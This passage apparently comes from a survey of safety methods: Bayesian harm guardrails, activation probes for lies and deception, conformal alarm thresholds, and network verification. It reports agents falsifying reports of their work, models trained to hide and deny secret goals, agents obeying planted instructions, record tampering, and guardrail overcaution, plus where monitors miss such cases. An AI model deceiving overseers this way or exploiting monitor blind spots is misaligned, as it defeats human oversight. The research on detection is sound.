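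Log-odds give a lot of weight to small risks, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts about as much as one from 50% to 90%. Where harm is already likely, the same threshold permits much larger increases in probability. For example, if p₀ is 30%, doubling the odds raises the probability to 46%.

The comparison also assumes that not answering is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where not answering is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent would need a safe default action.

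### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

The predictor's own errors could let harmful answers through. The 2026 paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a second threshold. Its main theorem states that, at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies any group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

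The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing steers training towards dangerous predictors.

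The figure of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is doubtful here, as it was with the runway corners, because one cause can produce all the errors. A predictor that gives the same probability of harm with and without the answer always calculates a rise of zero, so its guardrail allows everything. An untrained network whose estimates are all close to one half would behave in much the same way. This matters little if the system outputs only the network's own uninformative answers, but if the network is guarding a separate agent, all of the agent's proposals get through.

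Nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. The same problem applies to Lipschitz constants. An appendix gives a sharper bound, in which the share of dangerous predictors shrinks exponentially with the number of ways predictors of similar loss can differ. According to the paper, this advantage can disappear if the training loss barely penalises the harmful errors.

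A simpler result doesn't involve R or C. As computing power grows, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if it would be safe with a guardrail that used the exact posterior. The designers still have to show that it would be, because many individually acceptable answers can add up to a large risk. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of harm by 5% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 130-fold.

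Both results define safety relative to the posterior. In the three-theory example, a predictor that reports 0.035 is correct by this standard, even if theory B is true and the real risk is 0.2. The 2024 upper bound was meant to cover this case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

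### Is the true theory on the list?

The 2024 bound fails if the true theory has no prior weight. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The paper proves that the weights then never settle, and that each theory's weight comes close to 1 infinitely often. If heads meant harm, the upper bound would sometimes fall to 0.4 although the true probability is 0.5.

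*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, argues that nobody can check this assumption independently. Showing that the list contains a theory that is accurate about harm amounts to showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The 2026 paper's answer is to make the list as broad as possible by including any theory that someone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that favours short descriptions.

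This makes it more plausible that the true theory is on the list, but gives that theory very little prior weight. If each extra bit of description halves the prior weight, a theory 1,000 bits long starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹. To keep it in the plausible set with 95% probability, α would have to be even smaller, so the set would also contain a vast number of false theories. The 2026 guardrail avoids this problem by averaging, but it no longer provides an upper bound.

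### Refusals that more data cannot prevent

With a small α, a single false theory can block a harmless action. More data will rule out many false theories, but not all. If two theories agree about everything the agent has observed, the ratio of their weights never changes, even if only one of them predicts a disaster from an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour so that the agent can learn those actions are safe.

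Averaging should reduce these refusals, since a theory with little weight has little influence. But the 2026 paper also recommends withholding answers when uncertainty is large, and it doesn't estimate how often that would happen. Researchers can count the safe actions that a robot's filter refuses, but nobody has yet done this for a Bayesian guardrail outside the gambling machine.

### Who defines harm?

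The mathematics treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, but designers of the 2026 guardrail would describe harm in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a formula for harm is essentially impossible in matters involving people and society. If a description has several interpretations, he expects the predictor to become less certain, so the guardrail would probably reject the request.

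If the guardrail averages over interpretations of harm, whether it blocks an action depends on their weights. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a lenient interpretation and a 30% chance under a strict one. At a threshold of 5%, the guardrail blocks the action only if the strict interpretation has a weight of more than about 16%. A guardrail that used the highest plausible value would block it at much lower weights. The 2026 paper leaves the choice of harmful event to designers, and concedes that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But it argues that the definition needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

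Harm can also differ from recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish a theory about actual harm from a theory about what the records will show. An agent that tampered with the records would look harmless under the second theory. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the plausible set, so the cautious rule can block the first attempt at tampering. After a successful attempt, the data would wrongly favour the theory about the records.

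### Calculating the probabilities

The gambling machine example had few enough theories for an exact calculation, but a realistic system would need a neural network to approximate it. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, one of the 2024 paper's co-authors anticipates the objection that obtaining reliable probabilities is the hard part, and agrees with it. Bengio is more hopeful because such approximations can improve with more computing power, even without more data.

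An agent might also learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no imperfect guardrail can withstand a fully adversarial agent. He proposes having one network both choose the actions and judge their danger, and training it not to exploit cases where its own harm estimates are unreliable. The 2026 paper leaves agents of this kind to later work. Its guarantees also require training a predictor from scratch, so they would not apply to an existing language model that LawZero fine-tuned for the purpose.

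## Truth and deception read from a language model's activations

The guarantees of Bengio and colleagues don't cover language models already in use. For these models, researchers have tried to use activations to infer the hidden state, which is usually whether an answer is correct or whether the model is deceiving someone.

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, which has 3,584 entries in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples and choose weights that give one class positive scores and the other negative scores. The weights define a direction in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and the score measures how far the activations lie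 along it.

A tank's water level is hidden when no gauge measures it. Researchers with access to a language model can read every activation exactly, so there is no sensor error to bound, but they don't know which combination of activations, if any, corresponds to truth or deception. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the model's weights and the text it has processed completely determine its activations. A probe adds no information to the weights and text, but it can make some of the information they contain much easier to extract.

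### What the labels measure

Correctness is the easiest label to obtain, because a person or another model can compare an answer with a reference. But a wrong answer is a lie only if the model represents it as false, and researchers have no reference to check that against.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave intent aside and try to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of the following as evidence that a model believes something:

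- The text it has just processed clearly states it, for example in the output of a tool.
- The model says it under neutral conditions, but is likely to contradict it when the prompt adds pressure or an incentive.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, show why such evidence can be weak. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. The training may instead have changed the belief or produced a reflex. Proving that a test case is a lie is also circular, because researchers must establish what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore tend to contain only lies that some method can already expose.

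Labels can also be wrong. One existing test set labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under a harmless framing. Cooney and colleagues had an automated reviewer check the reference answers. It disagreed with 34% of them in the samples labelled as lies and 13% in those labelled as honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

A probe can also learn the wrong property if two properties always coincide in its training data. When a model answers truthfully throughout, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had an AUROC near zero when the model later answered falsely. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near zero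 means the probes ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe that tracked the model's answer instead of the truth would produce this result. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000.

A language model may lack the knowledge to judge whether a statement is true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for either label. To imitate such gaps, the study uses invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. The study's own probe has a third class, "neither", and in 16 models its directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites. However, invented names are an imperfect substitute for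 facts a model never learned, since a probe might detect only that a name is unfamiliar.

### Directions that change with the task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to recognise correct answers. They used three small language models and seven datasets: four of general questions, one of biology questions and two of mathematics problems. Probes trained on one dataset usually did much worse on another than probes trained on that other dataset, although they transferred fairly well among three of the general sets.

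Similarity between the probes' directions accounted for about a third of the variation in how well the probes transferred. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the general sets, but below 0.5 for most pairs. Calling the directions "orthogonal" is a slight exaggeration, because a similarity of 0.3 would still indicate something in common. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would nearly always have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

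Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. Azizian and colleagues also used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best combination of the directions from the other six, but this combination did worse than a direction fitted from scratch. A more complex probe made of 16 small networks was no better than a linear one.

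### A limit on endorsed wrong answers

Azizian and colleagues then tested whether a cautious threshold could make up for poor transfer. They trained and calibrated probes on six tasks, then used them to endorse answers on the seventh. The limit on the share of wrong answers endorsed was 30%. An endorsed wrong answer is a miss, and a rejected right answer is a false alarm. The 80th percentile in the table is across the held-out tasks and five repetitions.

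| Threshold | Wrong answers endorsed, average | Wrong answers endorsed, 80th percentile | Right answers endorsed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard conformal method met the limit on average over seven tasks, but in about a fifth of the tests it endorsed 47% or more of the wrong answers. That average doesn't help an operator who has only one new task.

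The method pools the wrong answers from all six tasks and assumes that the next wrong answer could have come from the same pool. But the activations cluster by task, and right and wrong answers differ little by comparison, so a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem is not exchangeable with wrong answers about history or biology. Nobody has the limit on how different a new task can be that the correction for a bounded shift would need.

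The multi-task version treats whole tasks as the exchangeable units, and it has only six. Even if the tasks were exchangeable and each had unlimited data, the strictest of the six thresholds would have only a 6/7 (86%) chance of being strict enough for a seventh task. Reaching 95% would take 19 tasks. Researchers also choose datasets for convenience, so it is doubtful that the next task resembles a random draw.

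This version kept misses low but rejected 76% of right answers, many more than the standard method did. If half of all answers were right, the average rates imply that about 73% of the answers it endorsed would be right, only slightly above the standard method's 69%. The plain probe's figure would be 60%.

### Predicting behaviour and abstaining when unsure

Probes are easier to check when they predict something researchers can later observe. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted what the model would do, such as which option it would choose or whether it would refuse to answer. A probe abstained if its confidence was below a threshold, and the model then ran as usual.

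With a 90% accuracy target, the probes made a prediction about refusal for 83% of a set of harmless and malicious requests, but for only 15% of one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and abstained on the rest. These predictions were right more than 90% of the time. The probes were less reliable at predicting whether the output would follow a required data format. Accuracy on that task fell as low as 84%, and the probe abstained on every case in one of three datasets.

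Ashok and May choose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the confident predictions on a validation set are right. This leaves no margin for the finite size of that set. The standard conformal guarantee wouldn't solve this, because it covers all cases together instead of only those where the probe makes a prediction.

The probes could not predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. Ashok and May attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge that such a prediction requires. The same problem could limit other probes for correctness, because if a model has learned a false fact, its activations may not contain any sign of the error.

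### Why a good ranking can give a poor alarm

Deception by an agent leaves more evidence than a wrong answer does, because a log shows what the agent did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as sorting email or returning purchases, under pressures such as service quotas or orders from a supposed authority. One agent could not forward a return label, so it wrote its own file under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's reports with the log and labelled any deception as falsification, concealment or equivocation.

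A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows how many deceptive runs the detectors caught at thresholds that allowed false alarms on a given share of neutral turns. A run is a complete attempt at a task, averaging 16 turns.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsifying runs caught | Runs with any kind of deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
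| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a deceptive run with an honest one, but the performance of an alarm that must rarely flag honest runs depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring honest runs. Suppose there are 1,000 honest runs and 100 deceptive ones. If 21 honest runs score above every deceptive run and the other 979 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.979, but an alarm that may flag at most 20 honest runs catches none of the deceptive ones.

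In one of Gao's tests, an agent read a web page or message containing a planted instruction, and a probe predicted whether the agent would obey. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a 5% limit on false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. AUROC and the share of cases caught under a false-alarm limit can also move in opposite directions. When Gao trained a probe for model refusals to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught with a 10% limit on false alarms rose from 78% to 81%.

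The rate of false alarms per turn also differs from the rate per run. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would affect 28% of runs with 16 turns. For the falsification probe, the share of non-falsifying runs with a false alarm must be below 5%, assuming that its AUROC covers the same runs as the table. If 5% of these runs had set off the alarm, each would have outranked the 16 falsifying runs that didn't. That alone would have lowered the AUROC by 0.05 × 16/37, or 0.022, but the AUROC is less than 0.022 below 1. The false alarms must therefore be concentrated in a few runs.

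Small errors in setting a threshold can change the results a lot. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which a deception probe had caught 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found that the original code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the probe judged each response by its average score. With a threshold set from response averages, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

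The AgentDecept result also provides little evidence about the deceiving model's own activations. The agents were Gemini models, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The probe therefore works more like a text classifier, and cannot detect anything Gemini represented that isn't evident from the transcript. The labels also exclude intent, so the probe learned to recognise misleading reports whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

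### How many honest cases a threshold needs

For a 5% limit, the minimum of 19 calibration cases guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. Gao sets a stricter requirement of 95% confidence that the particular threshold in use keeps to 5%. If the threshold is the highest score among n independent honest cases, it is too low only when all n fall in the lowest 95% of honest scores. The probability of this is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

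Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as separate cases, so Gao uses the highest score from each task. The table gives results for monitors that combine activations with features of the visible text.

| Event to predict | AUROC | Caught with a 5% limit | Caught with a 10% limit | Actual false alarms with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
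| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| The agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| The agent will fail its task on a website | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

Gao's procedure set no threshold in the website test because there were only 23 honest calibration cases, and even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29. The planted-instruction test had enough, with 100, but false alarms still exceeded the limit. A version using only activations raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate this high would have been about 0.2%. The excess probably arose because the test used different user tasks from the calibration.

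### Limiting false alarms or limiting misses

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits false alarms but explicitly sets no limit on misses. It applies a conformal threshold to the scores that language models give to suspicious emails, not to activations, but the calculation would be the same for a probe. Bista and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 2,000 legitimate emails with a 1% limit on false alarms.

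| Model | False alarms, ordinary → conformal threshold | Malicious emails and spam caught, ordinary → conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

The loss was largest for GPT-4o, an older model, because it gave only ten different scores. A threshold can't separate emails with the same score, so the next stricter setting let through many more malicious ones. The false-alarm limit also failed in some tests when the source of the emails changed. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, false alarms rose to 2.1%.

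The same mathematics can limit misses if the calibration cases are known lies. The 37 falsifying runs from AgentDecept would be enough for a fairly strict limit, provided none of them were training data. If the threshold were the lowest of their 37 scores, a new exchangeable falsifying run would have at most a 1 in 38 (2.6%) chance of going undetected. Judging from the catch rates, this threshold would cause false alarms on 2% to 5% of neutral turns.

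The guarantee would cover only runs like those 37, with similar agents, the same kinds of pressure and labels from the same judge. Mootz and colleagues could limit their robot filter's misses because a simulator supplied 598 hazards. Examples of a language model behaving honestly are easy to collect, but known examples of deception are scarce, and researchers often have to produce them artificially. Runs from a model that deceives in a new way, or that has learned to avoid the probe, would not be exchangeable with those examples.

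A limit on false alarms is easier to check in use, and therefore easier to justify, than a limit on missed deceptions. Operators can review alarms and count how many were mistaken, but missed deceptions usually go unnoticed. However, limiting false alarms does more to save operators time than to keep people safe.

### Larger probes and hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues show that probes can transfer better with far more training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, mostly with falsehoods evident from the text, and trained probes that combine activations from many tokens and six layers. They tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the visible actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the share of later steps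 in sabotaged runs that it flagged was at least 25 percentage points higher than for a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

These results make the failures that Azizian and colleagues found look less fundamental, although detecting contradictions of a known fact is a different task from detecting wrong answers. The results don't provide an error guarantee. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% threshold using the honest steps in the test itself, so the catch rates assume a threshold that an operator could not have known in advance.

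Hidden goals are harder to detect because the same denial can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to pursue a secret behaviour and deny it. An earlier probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the loss came from a threshold that did not suit the new cases.

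The larger probes did better on eight similar models, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them. Simply asking the model whether its answer was truthful, then comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial, worked about as well. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona shown to free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal.

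### What a sound envelope on a belief would require

For a single statement, a sound envelope could contain "believes it", "disbelieves it", "has no view", or any combination. To exclude any of the three, the designers would need a definition of belief that gives an answer for every model and context. They would then need to prove that their reading of the activations agrees with this definition on every input the model could receive, including inputs designed to break that agreement.

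The model with two kinds of customer shows how far we are from such a definition. Its weights are the same in both conversations, so whether it believes it has this goal may have no single answer. Intention is even harder to define, because it also concerns what the model is trying to achieve. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave intention out of their labels, as do Hollinsworth and colleagues.

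None of the methods described here offers a sound envelope on a belief or an intention. Any guarantees they offer cover only how often a score agrees with a label on exchangeable cases. Even a probabilistic claim about beliefs is out of reach for now. Cooney and colleagues describe what it would take to show that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself elsewhere. Researchers would have to verify the beliefs of the test models, rule out that a model's lies are easier to detect during tests than in use, and train models against the detector at least as hard as ordinary training might. They don't expect that anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence.

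A sound check is possible for the narrower question of whether a report is false. In one AgentDecept task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. If the log of its actions is complete and accurate, it proves the report false, whatever the model represented internally. But no log can disprove a model's denial that it has a hidden goal.

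## Rare failures of a network, bounded by proof or estimated from its weights

We cannot use a log to prove anything about inputs that a network has not yet received. For a network that will process billions of inputs, the hidden state may be the share on which it fails. Random testing measures this share well when it is one in a hundred, but when it is one in ten million, a test on 100,000 inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failures. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues assesses one proposed action at a time, whereas this section concerns everything the network might do.

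In principle, an analyst can bound or estimate a network's rare failures from its weights, because the weights and an input together determine the output. The analyst can try to do this by carrying either an envelope or an approximate probability distribution through the layers.

Suppose an output is the sum of 300 terms, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a sum above 50 is a failure. The sum must lie between −300 and 300 however the terms are related, but this bound is too wide to rule out a failure. If the terms are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 10 and the probability of failure is about 3 in 10 million. If the terms are always equal, the standard deviation is 173 and the probability of failure is 42%. Each term has the same distribution in both cases, so the estimate, unlike the bound, requires an assumption about how the terms depend on one another.

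### Carrying bounds through the layers

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2. But the output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The interval is too wide because the two neurons are never positive at the same time, and separate limits on each neuron can't represent that.

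Verifiers, the programs that prove such limits, have two main remedies. They can make each limit a linear function of the input. On this range ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and these limits add up to 1 for every x. They can also split the input range. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is at most 1, and the same holds with the neurons swapped when x is positive. Splitting is powerful but slow, because the number of cases can double with every neuron the verifier splits.

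*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems in the annual contest for these programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The table gives a few of the networks.

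| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What a tool must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to that of a simpler linear model |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every input value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |

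VGG16 was the largest network in the contest, but its size overstates what the tools can handle. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, and a problem's being on the list doesn't mean that any tool solved it. The contest's transformers are a better guide to language models, which have similar layers. These transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, has roughly 8,000 times as many parameters.

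Most proofs about image classifiers cover only images close to one chosen image. Proofs for the taxiing problem cover more, because a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Such a proof holds for every image the generator can produce from inputs within the chosen ranges, but not for every image a real camera could take.

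Even a sound method can produce a wrong verdict if the program has a bug. The organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a case very close to the limit can change from safe to unsafe depending on how the network is run. For networks too large for exact methods, two of the tools offer conformal prediction, which gives a calibrated envelope instead of a sound one.

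### Proving how often a small transformer is right

A limit on failures over all inputs requires a different kind of proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, differing only in random seed, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The team could run all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they knew the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. They devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy, nearly all of which avoid running every input.

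Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates a network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, carried out for one particular network. The length of the proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The team first worked out how the networks solve the task so that they could shorten the proofs. The attention mechanism, which sets how much each number influences the output, gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention. Knowing this let the team replace many inputs with a few representative ones.

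For example, the input 5, 20, 60, 31 contains four different numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get it right if it gets every input in a related set right. The inputs in this set keep the maximum, 60, and the last number, 31, fill the other places with values from the original list, and use at most three different numbers in total. The calculation therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers. Shorter proofs cover only pairs. They group inputs, check the worst case in each group, and count any uncertified input as an error.

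| What the calculation covers | Operations | Certified accuracy | Error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Pairs, without separating averages from the variation around them | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Pairs, with one of the crudest limits on leftover errors | 2 million | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

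The proof from combinations of three is about four million times shorter than running every input, and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five points. For rare failures, though, the last column matters most. The true error rate is 0.08%, and the upper bound from this proof is nearly 60 times as high. Of these proofs, only the complete enumeration could rule out a failure with a probability of one in a million, and adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the number of inputs to run by 64.

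Understanding a network more accurately gave tighter bounds without longer proofs. Many of the shorter proofs replaced the network's attention weights with a much simpler pattern that depends only on the size of each number. The closer a network's weights were to that pattern, the higher its certified accuracy tended to be.

The main obstacle was that small errors compound. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and the team could simplify the final product with little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst way the individual errors could combine. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Envelopes in the water-tank observers also widened from step to step, but here the widening happens within a single calculation. In practice the errors mostly cancel,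 like the independent terms in the sum of 300, but a proof has to show that they do.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. They suggest that one way forward is to replace worst-case limits with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded this work on proofs, has since developed estimates of that kind. In 2025 it refocused its research on outperforming random sampling, which Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* describes as more concrete than the center's earlier goals. In the main result so far, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

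The method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. With a maximum order of two, the method works as follows.

1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no covariances.
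2. Multiply by the layer's weights W. The averages m become Wm, and the covariance matrix S becomes WSWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function. Treat each neuron's value as normally distributed, and calculate the average and variance of its output. For ReLU, a formula gives both.
4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply their covariance by the average slope of each neuron's activation function.
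5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, then multiply by the output weights and report the averages.

In the network that computes the absolute value of x, each hidden neuron has an average output of 0.40, so the method correctly gives an average of 0.80 for their sum. Treating the two neurons as independent gives a variance of 0.68 for the sum, nearly twice the true value of 0.36. Step 4 multiplies a covariance of −1 by two average slopes of 0.5, which gives −0.25 where the true covariance is −0.16. The estimated variance is then 0.18, half the true value.

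The shortcut in step 4 fails here because each neuron's input completely determines the other's. If the correlation between their inputs were only 0.1, the error in the covariance would be about 3%. In a random network with n neurons per layer, covariances between different neurons are typically on the order of 1/√n, or about 0.06 for 256 neurons, so the shortcut works well.

A higher maximum order K captures more of the departure from a normal distribution but needs more computation. For a layer of 256 neurons, the table of covariances has 65,536 entries and the table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the largest table, which makes the method about n times faster when K is three or more.

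A neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the approximation for pairs can't replace the separate calculation in step 3. When the researchers removed this calculation and a related correction for odd values of K, the error stopped falling with width.

### When the estimate outperforms sampling

To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network, each with about n² operations per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs only about n/ε² operations in total, which makes it faster than sampling by a factor of n. The theorem has several conditions:

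- The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width n grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The target ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The error is also an average over random draws of the weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be much worse. Wu and colleagues believe the theorem extends beyond polynomials, and they used ReLU for most of their tests.

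At width 256, the methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and sometimes higher. With eight, the fourth-order methods did worse than sampling. The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, while that of sampling does not. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

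The advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. In these tests the last activation function was a switch that outputs 1 when a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is a probability. Sampling with N inputs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. The third-order method, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need over six million inputs to match that accuracy. The method remained better than every alternative tested until the probabilities were close to 1 in 50 million.

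All of these networks were untrained. Both the theorem and the accuracy of step 4 depend on their weights being random. Training creates the kind of dependence between neurons that made the method fail on the absolute value of x. The Alignment Research Center calls random networks the "base case" of a proof by induction, in which the inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. It expects the inductive step to be much harder and hasn't yet found it. When Wu and colleagues trained a small network by minimising a cumulant estimate of its error, the network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

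### Rare outputs of trained language models

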